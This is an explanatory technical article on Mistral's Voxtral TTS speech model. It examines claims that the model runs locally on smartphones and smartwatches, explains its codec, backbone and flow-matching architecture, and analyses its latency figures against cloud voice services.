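# Running Voxtral TTS locally on smartphones and smartwatches

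## What did Mistral say Voxtral TTS could do on phones and watches?

Voxtral TTS is a text-to-speech model, which turns written text into spoken audio. Mistral, an artificial intelligence company in Paris, released it in March 2026 and let people download it. It speaks nine languages and can imitate a person's voice from a recording a few seconds long. In interviews, a Mistral executive said the model was small enough for a laptop, a smartphone or even a smartwatch. If that is right, a phone or watch could speak in a lifelike voice without an internet connection.

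### Terms

Most high-quality synthetic speech comes from cloud voice services. An app sends text to a company's servers, which compute the audio and send it back, and the company usually charges by the character. ElevenLabs, Google and Amazon all sell speech this way. In on-device (or local) generation, the user's own phone, watch or laptop computes the audio, so a phone in flight mode could still read a saved e-mail aloud.

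Whether a device can run Voxtral TTS locally depends first on the model's size, because its parameters (also called weights), the numbers learned during training, must fit in memory while it generates speech. Mistral's announcement, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), lists 3.4 billion parameters for processing text, 390 million for supplying acoustic detail and 300 million for converting between audio and compact codes. Together, these 4.1 billion or so parameters take up roughly 8 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Quantisation, which stores the same numbers with fewer bits, would cut this to about 2 gigabytes at 4 bits each, but might make the speech sound worse.

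A model has open weights when its maker publishes the parameters for download. The licence may still restrict what people do with them, and Mistral's licence for Voxtral TTS rules out commercial use.

Two common measures of speed are time to first audio and the real-time factor (RTF). Time to first audio is the delay between sending the text and receiving the first sound. RTF is the generation time divided by the length of the audio, so a device that takes 5 seconds to produce 10 seconds of speech has an RTF of 0.5. If the RTF is above 1, the device generates speech more slowly than it plays, and playback will stall unless the device buffers some audio first. Some people invert the ratio, so that higher is better. Mistral did this in its announcement, giving an RTF of about "9.7x", which is 0.10 in the usual form.

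### The release and the rest of the Voxtral family

Mistral's announcement is dated Monday 23 March 2026, but the press coverage came on Thursday 26 March, and Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) gives the 26th as the release date. Mistral probably prepared the page early in the week and published it that Thursday.

The nine languages are English, French, German, Spanish, Dutch, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi and Arabic. The downloadable version is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and comes with 20 preset voices. Mistral calls both the download and its model card (a page of technical notes) *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. The last four digits stand for March 2026.

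Mistral has used the name "Voxtral" for several models, most of which take speech as input, and Voxtral TTS was the first to produce it. The original Voxtral, from July 2025, transcribed and translated recordings, summarised them and answered questions about them. In February 2026 Mistral followed it with Voxtral Transcribe 2, a pair of transcription models, one for finished recordings and one for live audio.

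The smartwatch claim is also older than Voxtral TTS. In VentureBeat's *Mistral drops Voxtral Transcribe 2*, an article on the February release, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science operations, said that people would want transcription to happen "on a laptop, a phone, or a smartwatch", and that Mistral made this possible "because the model is only 4 billion parameters". A month later he said much the same of Voxtral TTS, which also has about four billion parameters. So a report that "Voxtral" runs on some phone may well concern transcription. It would show that the phone can hold a model of this size, but not how fast it could generate speech, which is a different computation with additional parts.

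### The claims side by side

Stock made the device claims for Voxtral TTS in two interviews around its release. One was a telephone call with the technology site TechCrunch, from which OODA Loop's *Mistral releases a new open-source model for speech generation* quotes at some length. The other was with VentureBeat. A third outlet described the hardware more cautiously and in its own words, in SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026). The table puts these next to what Mistral itself wrote. ("Edge devices" are machines that compute where the user is, away from any data centre, and a GPU is a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI computation.)

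| Who and where | Devices | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stock to TechCrunch, quoted by OODA Loop | "a smartwatch, a smartphone, a laptop, or other edge devices" | The model "can fit" on them |
| Stock to VentureBeat | "any laptop or any smartphone", and "super old chips" | It runs, needs three gigabytes of memory when quantised, and is "still going to be real time" |
| SiliconANGLE | Modern laptops, mid-range desktop GPUs, "some high-end mobile devices" | It can run, on the mobile devices "at high compression" |
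| Mistral, announcement | No phone or watch | "Lightweight", with very low latency |
| Mistral, model card | A single GPU with at least 16 gigabytes of memory | It can run there in its released 16-bit form |

Stock said Voxtral TTS could fit on a watch, which is a weaker claim than the one he made for phones. A model fits if the device has room for its parameters, but to be useful it must also run fast enough that the listener does not have to wait. In a separate interview, Stock claimed real-time speed for laptops, smartphones and old chips, but he did not mention watches in that answer. Headlines and summaries can easily merge the two interviews into a claim that Voxtral TTS generates speech in real time on a watch, which he did not say in either.

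Stock's claim about phones is bolder and more specific, and others can check his figure of three gigabytes. He called Voxtral TTS "a 3B model", which is roughly right for the largest part alone. Spread over all 4.1 billion parameters, three gigabytes comes to just under 6 bits each, a plausible degree of quantisation. But "any smartphone" is hard to reconcile with that figure. On a phone with 4 gigabytes of memory, the model would take three quarters of it, leaving 1 gigabyte for the operating system and other apps. SiliconANGLE's wording, which includes "some" and "high-end", fits the arithmetic better, although the outlet reported no test either. Stock did not say which phone or old chip he had in mind, or how much quality the quantised model loses.

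VentureBeat also reported a time to first audio of 90 milliseconds and speech generation at about six times real time (an RTF of roughly 0.17), but it didn't name the hardware. Mistral's similar published figures, including a latency of 70 milliseconds, come from a data-centre GPU. Because VentureBeat's numbers appear a few lines above Stock's remark about smartphones, a reader could easily take them for phone performance.

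### What Mistral put in writing

Mistral wrote its announcement for companies that want automated voices at scale. It called the model compact, cheap and fast, and promised "full control and customization for enterprises looking to own their voice AI stack". Its example is a customer support line where the voice explains an unexpected charge on an account. In this setting, "lightweight" means that a company needs fewer or smaller servers.

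On the model card, Mistral also recommends running the model with vLLM-Omni, a program for serving models from a GPU, and the sample code sends text over a network connection to whatever machine hosts the model. The card's nine use cases include call centres, banking, factories and logistics, and the closest to a personal device is "automotive and in-vehicle systems". Mistral's product page for speech, *Speech intelligence that passes the human test*, also uses the phrase "on-device" in connection with cars, offering "lightweight on-device models" for voice interfaces that do not depend on the cloud. A car can carry a larger computer than a phone can and has a far larger battery.

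The 16 gigabytes on the model card covers the 16-bit weights that Mistral released, plus some working memory. Stock was speaking of a quantised version, so the figure does not contradict his claim. Hugging Face lists twelve quantised versions derived from the release. Mistral's documentation page for the model, *Voxtral TTS*, gives "N/A" for the GPU memory required at precisions from 16 bits down to 4.

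Speed figures for small devices are missing as well. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet, Ehrenberg et al., 2026), the research paper that accompanied the release, reports timings on a single Nvidia H200, a GPU built for data centres. It gives results for 1, 16 and 32 simultaneous requests and concludes that one H200 can serve more than 30 people at once. This is evidence that the model runs efficiently on servers, but the paper has no data on how it performs on a phone chip for one listener.

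Mistral's demonstrations do not show Voxtral TTS running on a phone or watch. In its tutorial *Designing a speech-to-speech assistant*, Mistral built an assistant that wakes when the user presses a keyboard shortcut and answers in a voice from AI Studio, the company's online platform. Slator reported that Mistral showed live spoken translation at a technical session on 2 April, with Voxtral TTS as the last step. Mistral Large, a language model far too big for a phone, did the translating. In an interview with VentureBeat, Stock imagined someone planning a holiday on a computer and then asking a phone for an update on the way to work. That describes how people might talk to an AI agent, and it would work equally well with speech generated on a server.

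None of this material includes a phone or watch app that generates speech locally with Voxtral TTS, or a measurement on either device. Mistral's case for phones and watches therefore rests on what Stock told two reporters. He is well placed to know, as a senior scientist and the company's first employee. Mistral may also have run tests that it never published, but outsiders cannot repeat them without knowing the device, the precision and the result.

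### Voxtral 3

Mistral has since replaced its March model. On 20 October 2026 it launched Voxtral 3, a family of four models, together with a toolkit for building voice agents. Three of the models transcribe speech, and the fourth, Voxtral Mini TTS 3, is a new model that generates it. Mistral's announcement, *Voxtral 3*, says the new speech model covers more than 35 languages and 50 dialects, compared with nine languages for the March model. Mistral's current audio documentation, *Voice*, lists 34 emotion tags and two pace tags that developers can use to direct the new voice, none of which the March model accepts. KIberblick's *Voxtral 3* (2026) lists a price of $13 per million characters, down from $16. There was never a Voxtral TTS 2. The 3 is the family's number, and Mistral's model list goes straight from Voxtral TTS to Voxtral Mini TTS 3.

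The two models' names can be confused because Mistral's documentation sometimes shortens the new model's name to "Voxtral TTS 3". Software that calls the March model through Mistral's servers uses the identifier "voxtral-mini-tts-2603", and the new model's identifier is "voxtral-mini-tts-3-0".

The new model's size is unclear, as the audio documentation has no parameter count for it. Mistral gave 4 billion parameters for one of the transcription models, Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3. The speech model may be a similar size because its name also includes "Mini", but this is a guess.

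Nobody can download Voxtral 3, which is the more important change for phones and watches. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, found nothing from Voxtral 3 on Hugging Face and so left the speech model off a list of voices to run at home. Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026), a French review of the launch, found the same after checking the licences of all four models, and called this the first Voxtral generation without any open models. Mistral does offer to install Voxtral 3 on a customer's own infrastructure, but anyone who wants the whole system on private servers has to go through its sales team. It advertises Voxtral 3 for contact centres, service desks, virtual assistants and "hands-free copilots". In the new announcement, Mistral makes no claim like Stock's about smartphones and smartwatches. Its longer technical post of 1 December, *Voxtral Transcribe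 3*, covers the transcription models.

Mistral deprecated the March model on 31 October 2026 and directs new projects to its successor. Deprecation does not disable downloaded copies, and the March weights are still the only ones Mistral has released for a model that generates speech. Anyone who wants a Voxtral voice on a phone or watch without a server therefore has to use the March model.

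## How does Voxtral TTS turn text into speech?

Voxtral TTS uses three neural networks to generate speech in frames of 80 milliseconds each. The example sentence in the sample code on Mistral's model card, "Paris is a beautiful city!", takes about two seconds to say, or 25 frames. The backbone (3.4 billion parameters) processes the text and determines the broad content of each frame. The flow-matching transformer (390 million) then adds detail such as the timbre of the voice. (A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models.) Finally, the codec (300 million) turns the frames into sound. This section describes the codec first because its design determines what a frame contains.

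### The codec

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that describe the sound wave. Voxtral TTS outputs 24,000 samples a second, or 48,000 for the five-word sentence about Paris. A language model generates its output one step at a time, so producing every sample this way would take far too long. A neural audio codec shortens the list by replacing the samples with a much smaller number of codes. *Neural audio codecs*, an explainer from the research laboratory Kyutai, describes this as the standard way to connect audio to language models.

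The codec's encoder cuts the audio into patches of 240 samples, or 10 milliseconds, and converts each patch to 1,024 numbers. Three processing blocks then each halve the rate, which takes it from 100 patches a second to 12.5 frames a second. A fourth block reduces each frame to 292 numbers. The encoder compares 256 of these, as a group, with 8,192 stored patterns and keeps only the index of the closest pattern, which is the frame's semantic code. It squeezes each of the other 36 numbers into the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to one of 21 evenly spaced levels, which gives the frame's 36 acoustic codes.

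A choice among 8,192 patterns takes log₂ 8192 = 13 bits, and a choice among 21 levels takes log₂ 21, or about 4.39 bits. The bitrate is therefore

12.5 × (log₂ 8192 + 36 × log₂ 21) ≈ 12.5 × (13 + 158.1) ≈ 2,140 bits a second,

or 2.14 kilobits. Uncompressed audio with 16 bits per sample needs 384 kilobits a second, about 180 times as much. The acoustic codes account for more than nine tenths of the compressed data.

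The semantic code gets its name from how Mistral trained it. According to the research paper, *Voxtral TTS*, Mistral ran Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on the same audio as the codec and used its attention weights to match frames to pieces of words. For each piece, the training procedure averaged the semantic vectors of the matching frames and pulled that average towards Whisper's internal representation by maximising the cosine similarity between the two. As a result, the semantic code mostly carries what someone is saying, and most of what distinguishes one speaker's voice from another's has to go into the acoustic codes.

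Compression on this scale loses some detail, which limits how good the speech can sound however well the other two networks perform. Mistral tested its codec against Mimi, an earlier one from Kyutai, by compressing and restoring recordings of expressive speech. At nearly the same bitrate, Mistral's codec did better on every measure in the paper, including PESQ, an automatic estimate of perceived quality that runs to about 4.5, where it scored 3.05 against Mimi's 2.67. But with twice as many bits, Mimi reached 3.18 and preserved the speaker's identity better, with a similarity score of 0.902 against 0.843 for Mistral's codec. Some of the difference between a real voice and its Voxtral imitation may therefore come from the codec.

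### The backbone

Mistral built the backbone on Ministral 3B, a small language model it had trained to predict text. The backbone has 26 layers, each working with vectors of 3,072 numbers, according to *Voxtral TTS Q4 GGUF*, a 4-bit conversion of Voxtral TTS by the developer TrevorJS.

The input is a row of such vectors, with the voice sample first and the text after it. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own vector in a large table. For each frame of the voice sample, the program looks up one vector for each of the frame's 37 codes and adds them together, so each frame takes up one position. A 10-second sample fills 125 positions, while "Paris is a beautiful city!" needs fewer than ten. The downloadable version lacks the encoder weights needed to process a new recording, according to the documentation of the speech library *any-tts*,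 so it starts from ready-made vectors for its preset voices.

Voxtral TTS learned pronunciation from recordings paired with transcripts. Many older speech systems, and some small current ones, first convert spelling into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, but Voxtral TTS does not. To prepare it for text as people write it, Mistral had a language model rewrite some transcripts so that the training data included both "5 - 4" and "five minus four".

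The backbone processes the voice sample and the text together, then advances one frame at a time. Each pass produces a hidden state, a vector of 3,072 numbers that encodes what should come next, given the voice, the text and the speech so far. A small output layer converts the hidden state into a score for each of the 8,192 semantic codes and for an end-of-audio marker. vLLM's source code for the model always picks the option with the highest score. Once the flow-matching transformer supplies the 36 acoustic codes, the complete frame goes back into the backbone as input for the next pass. The program stores intermediate results for all earlier positions, so each pass computes only the newest one.

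Since every frame depends on the frames before it, no chip can compute all 25 frames of the Paris sentence at once. The loop ends when the end-of-audio marker gets the highest score. Mistral says the model can natively generate up to two minutes of audio, which is 1,500 frames, and that its own servers handle longer texts by "smart interleaving". An app that runs the model locally would need its own way to split a long article.

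This frame-by-frame method can also make audible mistakes, such as skipping a word or adding one that is not in the text. Mistral reduced these errors with a second round of training called direct preference optimisation. The model generated several spoken versions of the same text. Mistral used automatic measures, such as word errors and resemblance to the voice sample, to pick out better and worse versions, then trained the model to make the better ones more likely. In German, the word error rate (the share of words that a transcription model gets wrong when transcribing the output) fell from 4.08% to 0.83%. Hindi was the only language where the rate got worse, rising from 3.39% to 4.99%.

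### The flow-matching transformer

The backbone can score each of the 8,192 semantic codes, but it couldn't score every combination of acoustic codes. Each frame has 36 codes with 21 levels each, which gives about 4 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. The flow-matching transformer instead treats the acoustic codes as 36 continuous numbers and rounds them to the nearest levels at the end.

It starts from 36 random numbers and moves them, in eight steps, towards values that suit the frame. At each step the network receives the backbone's hidden state h, the current numbers x and the time t, which runs from 0 to 1. Its output is a velocity v for each of the 36 numbers, meaning how fast it should change and in which direction. The program then applies Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a changing velocity:

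x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v · Δt, with Δt = 1/8.

If one of the numbers starts at −0.40 and its velocity is 1.2, the first step takes it to −0.40 + 1.2/8 = −0.25. The network then computes a new velocity from there. Because vLLM's code draws new random numbers for every frame, the same sentence can sound slightly different each time.

To teach the network these velocities, Mistral mixed the acoustic values of real frames with varying amounts of noise. The correct velocity was the difference between the real values and the noise. When a mixture is mostly noise, it could have come from many real frames, so the best prediction is an average of them all. The prediction becomes more specific as the noise decreases, which is why the model takes several steps instead of one. In Mistral's tests, quality improved markedly from two steps to eight. With more than eight, the voice resembled the sample very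 slightly better, but word errors went up a little.

At every step, the network actually computes two velocities, one with the hidden state and one with zeros in its place. The second is a guess at what speech sounds like in general, without knowledge of this voice or this text. (The network learned to make such guesses because Mistral withheld the hidden state 10% of the time in training.) The program blends the two:

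v = α · v(with h) + (1 − α) · v(without h), with α = 1.2.

The blend is 1.2 times the informed velocity minus 0.2 times the general one. If the informed velocity for one number is 0.5 and the general one is 0.3, the blend is 0.54, slightly further from the general velocity than the informed one was. Developers of image generators use the same technique, called classifier-free guidance, to make pictures follow a description more closely.

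A higher α improved nearly all of Mistral's automatic scores, but human listeners found that the speech followed the voice sample too closely and missed emotions implied by the text. For example, good news might sound flat if the voice was cloned from a flat recording. Mistral chose an α of 1.2, which worked best with professional recordings, and suggests that a higher value may help with noisier ones.

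Guidance also explains why Mistral's paper gives eight function evaluations per frame while its announcement gives 16. The paper counts Euler steps, and notes elsewhere that each step needs two passes through the network. Eight steps take 16 passes, so the two documents almost certainly describe the same procedure.

A program can run each pair of passes as one batch, as vLLM's code does. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but the chip has to fetch the network's parameters from memory only eight times per frame.

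Mistral considered two other ways to generate the acoustic codes. A depth transformer, which Kyutai used in its speech model Moshi, predicts them one after another, so each frame would take 36 steps. MaskGIT, a method from image generation, fills in missing codes over several rounds, but its network must process 38 positions at a time. The flow-matching transformer processes three, one each for h, t and x. According to the *Voxtral TTS* paper, both alternatives performed reasonably well, but listeners preferred flow matching, especially for its expressiveness. The paper gives no scores for this comparison.

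The paper also says flow matching takes less computation, comparing its eight evaluations with the depth transformer's 36 steps. That comparison leaves out guidance. With guidance, flow matching makes 16 passes of three vectors each, or 48 vectors per frame, so it would need more arithmetic than a depth transformer of the same size. But it needs only eight steps in sequence, and a chip can do the arithmetic within each step in parallel. For a single listener, flow matching is likely to be the better choice, since the chip may spend more time fetching parameters than multiplying them.

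### From codes to sound

The codec's decoder reverses the encoder's steps. It converts the 37 codes of each frame back to 292 numbers and raises the rate from 12.5 positions a second to 100. It then produces 240 samples for each position, which restores the original rate of 24,000 samples a second. The decoder has eight transformer layers and five convolution layers, which combine neighbouring positions.

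To reconstruct a frame, the decoder uses only that frame and a limited number of earlier ones, so it can start decoding a sentence before the backbone reaches the end. In Mistral's server setup, the backbone and the flow-matching transformer run in one loop and the decoder runs in another. The first loop puts finished frames into a buffer, and when the buffer reaches a set length, the program sends them to the decoder as a chunk. If the chunk length were five frames, the decoder could produce the first 0.4 seconds of the Paris sentence while the first loop was still generating the other 20 frames.

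Each chunk also includes some frames from the previous one, so that the pieces join without an audible break. *Engineering TTS Inference in vLLM-Omni* (vLLM, 2026) describes the trade-off in choosing a chunk size, with examples from other speech models. Small chunks give the decoder too little context to keep the sound continuous, while large ones make the listener wait longer for the first sound. For Qwen3-TTS, which has a similar two-stage design, the vLLM team used a small first chunk and larger ones afterwards, and gave the decoder 25 earlier frames as context.

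Streaming lets playback start sooner but slightly increases the total work, because the decoder processes the overlapping frames twice. Only the audio is streamed, as the backbone needs the text before it can begin. To start speaking while a chatbot is still generating its answer, an app would have to send the text in pieces, perhaps a sentence at a time.

### The work in one second of speech

The table shows roughly what a device has to compute for each second of audio, after it has processed the voice sample and the text. The last column counts multiplications between parameters and the numbers passing through the network.

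| Part | Runs per second of speech | Parameters used in each run | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 12.5 passes | 3.0 billion | 38 billion |
| Flow-matching transformer | 200 evaluations, or 100 if the pairs are batched | 0.35 billion, on three vectors | 210 billion |
| Codec decoder | Up to 100 positions, 240 samples each | 0.15 billion | At most 15 billion |

These are estimates from the published dimensions. The backbone's figure is below 3.4 billion because about 0.4 billion of its parameters form the table of text vectors, where the program only looks up entries. The flow-matching transformer has three layers, each about as large as one of the backbone's 26. The decoder's figure is based on the assumption that it has half of the codec's 300 million parameters, since Mistral describes the codec as symmetric. It excludes the overlap between chunks.

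The flow-matching transformer is less than an eighth the size of the backbone but needs more than five times as many multiplications. The *Voxtral TTS* paper likewise identifies it as the computational bottleneck in generating the codes. The two read more similar amounts from memory. The backbone reads its 3.0 billion parameters 12.5 times, or 38 billion in all, and the flow-matching transformer reads 35 billion if the program batches the pairs and 70 billion if it does not. A calculation based only on the backbone would therefore miss about half of the reading and most of the arithmetic.

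To keep up with playback, a device has to complete one backbone pass, all eight Euler steps and the decoder's share of the work every 80 milliseconds. The Euler steps are the easiest part to cut because using fewer requires no retraining. TrevorJS's version lets users choose fewer, and Whisper perfectly transcribed a short test sentence generated with only three. That shows the words were clear but is little evidence of how natural the voice sounded, and in Mistral's own tests, quality suffered below eight steps.

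The decoder could take longer on a phone than its small share of the arithmetic suggests. *T-Mimi* (2026), a paper on generating speech on phones, reports that the convolution layers in Mimi's decoder cause significant delays because they run poorly on mobile processors. It replaces them with transformer layers. Voxtral's decoder also contains convolutions of this kind, but they may cause less delay because they handle at most 100 positions per second of audio, while Mimi's convolutions operate at rates up to that of individual audio samples.

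## What does the 70-millisecond latency figure measure?

The 70-millisecond figure measures how long a server takes to produce the first piece of audio when it has no other requests to handle, excluding network delay. Mistral measured it on an H200 data-centre GPU, not on a phone. According to Mistral's documentation, users of its cloud service waited more than ten times as long for the first sound.

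### The benchmark

The 70-millisecond figure covers only the wait for the first chunk of audio. Mistral measured it on the H200 by sending one request at a time through vLLM-Omni, each with 500 characters of text and a 10-second voice sample. The *Voxtral TTS* paper gives a throughput of 119 characters a second, so the whole text took about 500/119 = 4.2 seconds. At an RTF of 0.103, that is about 41 seconds of speech.

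The paper reports four sets of results:

| Simultaneous requests | CUDA graphs | Latency | RTF | Characters per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 133 ms | 0.258 | Not given |
| 1 | Yes | 70 ms | 0.103 | 119 |
| 16 | Yes | 331 ms | 0.237 | 879 |
| 32 | Yes | 552 ms | 0.302 | 1,431 |

A GPU runs a neural network as a long series of small programs called kernels, which the server's main processor normally launches one at a time. The flow-matching transformer is small and runs many times per frame, so launching a kernel can take longer than running it. CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, can record the whole series as a CUDA graph, which the GPU can replay after a single command. Mistral recorded all eight Euler steps this way. Each recording works only for a fixed number of requests, so the server makes several at startup and pads smaller batches with zeros to fit.

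With the recordings, the time to generate an 80-millisecond frame fell from 20.6 milliseconds (0.258 × 80) to 8.2. The model still did the same arithmetic, so at least 60% of the original time was overhead. vLLM's measurements of Qwen3-TTS show a similar problem. With 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy on average only 14% of the time in the model's first stage and 6% in the second, and it was often waiting for Python code.

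The paper does not break down the 70 milliseconds, but the first two rows of the table allow a rough estimate. Suppose the first chunk contains n frames, and everything else (processing the voice sample and text, then decoding the chunk) takes c milliseconds with or without CUDA graphs. Then

c + 20.6n = 133 and c + 8.2n = 70.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 12.4n = 63, so n is about 5 and c is about 29. On this estimate, the server spent about 40 milliseconds generating the first 0.4 seconds of speech and about 30 milliseconds on everything else.

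Even with CUDA graphs, the H200 ran well short of its limit. Nvidia rates its memory bandwidth at 4.8 terabytes a second. For each frame, the chip has to read about 6 gigabytes of parameters for the backbone and 5.6 for the eight flow-matching steps. That should take about 2.4 milliseconds, but it took 8.2. The benchmark therefore depends on the software as well as the chip, so scaling the 70 milliseconds by the difference in memory bandwidth would not give a reliable estimate for a phone. Phones also lack CUDA, so any app would need another way to reduce the software overhead.

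Latency rises with the number of simultaneous requests because they share the GPU. With 32 requests, latency was 552 milliseconds, but the server generated 12 times as many characters per second as with one, and no client had to pause for a late chunk. In vLLM's tests of Qwen3-TTS on two Nvidia H20 GPUs, the mean wait for the first audio rose from 71 milliseconds with one request to 1,128 with 64. A phone generating speech for its owner would handle only one request at a time, as in Mistral's headline test.

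Outsiders with an H200 can repeat most of the benchmark, but without the encoder weights they would have to use a preset voice, which may take slightly more or less time to process than a 10-second recording.

### 70 or 90 milliseconds

Press coverage in March gave two latencies, both from Mistral. The Decoder's *Mistral's first open-weight TTS model Voxtral clones voices* reported 70 milliseconds, while VentureBeat reported 90 milliseconds and a speed of about six times real time. An early copy of Mistral's announcement, which still has "XXX" in place of the price, gives 90 milliseconds and a real-time factor (RTF) of "≈6x". The published version gives 70 milliseconds and "≈9.7x" for the same length of text and voice sample.

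According to a note on Mistral's model card, the inverted ratio used for both speeds comes from the company's benchmark script. The speeds correspond to RTFs of 0.17 and 0.10, so generating a minute of speech would take 10 seconds at the first speed and about 6 at the second.

Mistral probably improved its serving software just before the release. An RTF of 0.17 falls between the paper's results with and without CUDA graphs. It also roughly fits the estimate above, since five frames at 13.3 milliseconds each, plus 29 milliseconds for everything else, come to 96 milliseconds. VentureBeat seems to have used the earlier material, as its percentages for Mistral's listening tests also differ from the paper's.

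Mistral changed the wording as well as the number. The early copy called the 90 milliseconds "TTFA" (time to first audio), but the same page gave Voxtral's TTFA as about 0.7 seconds in a comparison with Google's Gemini voice. Both figures can be right only if they measure different things, presumably the model alone and the full cloud service. The published announcement calls the 70 milliseconds "model latency", which is more accurate, and leaves out the 0.7 seconds.

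### The wait through Mistral's API

An app that uses Mistral's cloud service sends its text through an API. The service's documentation page, *Text to Speech*, still gave the older processing time of about 90 milliseconds. It also gave an end-to-end time to first audio of about 0.8 seconds for PCM and 3 seconds for MP3.

PCM is uncompressed audio, which the server can send as soon as it has decoded a chunk. MP3 needs far less data, but users would wait nearly four times as long. The format does not require such a long wait, because an MP3 encoder works on blocks of 24 milliseconds at Voxtral's sampling rate. The server may have been collecting a longer stretch of speech before compressing it.

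Developers noticed that the Voxtral TTS API took much longer than 90 milliseconds to return audio. In *Voxtral TTS API 1,230ms TTFB in real-time voice agent pipeline*, a thread on the forum of LiveKit, which makes software for live audio and video, one developer reported waiting about 1,230 milliseconds for the first byte of audio. The developer had requested one or two sentences of speech in MP3 format over a connection that was already open. The same setup took 40 to 90 milliseconds with Cartesia's Sonic model and about 250 with Smallest.ai's Lightning. A second developer reported about 1,000 milliseconds from Mistral. Another member cited Mistral's documentation and explained that the 90 milliseconds covered only the model's processing time.

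These are two individual reports from spring 2026, when the service was new, so they do not show how fast it became later. Both are consistent with Mistral's documentation, which puts the wait at around a second, not a tenth of one. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* sets a target of 100 milliseconds and an upper limit of 250 for the speech step of a voice agent, a program that holds spoken conversations. Twilio, which sells telephone and messaging services to developers, describes these as starting benchmarks for a straightforward agent in November 2025. Mistral's 0.8 seconds is more than three times the upper limit.

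ElevenLabs' *Understanding latency* lists the usual sources of delay in a cloud voice service, which may account for the other 0.7 seconds. The trip across the internet and back typically takes 20 to 200 milliseconds, and checking and scheduling the request takes a few more. When the servers are busy, requests also have to queue. Load could explain much of Mistral's delay, since even an H200 takes 552 milliseconds when it has 32 requests to handle, excluding network time.

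The listener may wait longer, because many audio players store the first part of a stream before playing it, in case the connection slows down. ElevenLabs says a buffer of 500 milliseconds is common. The LiveKit developer measured only until the first audio data arrived, so any such buffer would add to the 1,230 milliseconds.

VentureBeat missed this distinction. It wrote that a chatbot can take two or three seconds to respond but a voice agent cannot, and that 90 milliseconds separates a natural interaction from a robotic one. Users of Mistral's API never got a response that fast, and with MP3 they could expect to wait about three seconds.

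### ElevenLabs, Google and Amazon

ElevenLabs publishes the most detailed figures. Its *Latency optimization* gives a median of about 100 milliseconds for the company's two fastest models, Flash v2.5 and Eleven v4 Turbo, excluding delays from the network and the customer's own software. With the network included, Flash customers in North America, Europe and South East Asia can expect the first byte in 100 to 150 milliseconds, and those in South Asia and North East Asia in 150 to 200. A total of 100 milliseconds leaves no time for the network if the model itself takes 100, so the regional figures may date from when ElevenLabs put Flash's latency at about 75.

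Eleven v4 Turbo came out on 28 September 2026. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) reports that its median time to first speech is about 150 milliseconds, against 262 to 814 for the other models it compares. Staniszewski and Dabkowski founded ElevenLabs, so this is a company's test of its own product. Vapi, which provides tools for building voice agents, tested an older ElevenLabs model, Turbo v2.5, over a live connection in June 2026 and measured a median of 265 milliseconds across 50 trials, including the network.

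Google and Amazon describe their latency mostly in words. Google Cloud says it optimised Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS for "low latency" and lists streaming among its output options. Mistral's early comparison with Gemini used a preview version that could only return the whole recording at once, so it is out of date. In *Gemini Flash TTS speed?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, codertradergamer estimated that Gemini started speaking about two seconds later than ElevenLabs and sometimes paused between sentences. Someone replied that these delays were a known challenge. The estimate is one user's impression, without a date or a measurement.

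Only one number is available for the newest voices in Polly, Amazon's speech service. In Amazon's internal tests, a new way of sending text processed 970 words 39% faster than the old one, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon Polly launches Bidirectional Streaming API to cut text-to-speech latency* (2026). This figure measures total time, so it does not show how soon the first sound arrives.

| Service | Figure | Network included? |
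|---|---|---|
| Voxtral TTS on an H200 | 70 ms | No |
| Voxtral TTS through Mistral's API | About 0.8 s (PCM) or 3 s (MP3) | Yes, as an end-to-end figure |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 and v4 Turbo | About 100 ms | No |
| ElevenLabs Flash, by region | 100–200 ms | Yes |
| ElevenLabs v4 Turbo, time to first speech | About 150 ms | Unclear |
| ElevenLabs Turbo v2.5, measured by Vapi | 265 ms | Yes |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | "Low latency" | No figure |
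| Amazon Polly, generative voices | 39% less total time for 970 words | Unclear |

Mistral said in its announcement that Voxtral TTS and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 had a similar time to first audio. The comparison is fair for the models alone, since Voxtral TTS takes 70 milliseconds and Flash v2.5 about 100, although Mistral tested on an otherwise idle GPU. It does not hold for the two cloud services, where ElevenLabs' published figures are at most a quarter of Mistral's.

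Amazon tested bidirectional streaming, in which an app sends text and receives audio at the same time. This matters when a language model is still writing the answer. Amazon announced it for Polly's generative voices in *Amazon Polly expands Generative TTS engine with 10 new voices* (2026), and Google Cloud's *Synthesize speech with bidirectional streaming* describes the same method. ElevenLabs also offers it. According to the reply on the LiveKit forum, Mistral's API did not accept text this way, so an app had to wait for at least a complete piece of text before sending it. If a language model takes half a second to write the first sentence, that half-second adds to the delay.

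### What changes when a phone or watch does the work

Generating speech locally avoids the delays from sending data over the internet, checking each request and queuing behind other customers. The remaining delay is more predictable because it doesn't depend on signal strength or server load. The audio player can also use a smaller buffer if the device generates speech comfortably faster than it plays.

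Against this, the device has a much slower chip than an H200. If every part of the work slowed down by the same factor, latency would rise in proportion to the RTF:

latency ≈ 70 ms × RTF / 0.103.

A device with an RTF of 1, which only just keeps up with playback, would take about 680 milliseconds to produce the first audio. Mistral's documentation lists 0.8 seconds for its cloud service, so a phone could plausibly start speaking as soon as the cloud service does. To match the 150 milliseconds of ElevenLabs' Eleven v4 Turbo, the phone would need an RTF of about 0.22, which means generating speech more than four times faster than real time.

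The parts would not all slow down equally on a phone. The chip can process the voice sample and the text in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic at once, so a phone may fall further behind an H200 on this step than in the frame-by-frame loop. The voice sample comes before the text in the input, so the results for a preset voice are the same every time, and an app could store them rather than recompute them. The app could also use a first chunk of fewer than five frames, at the risk of an audible join.

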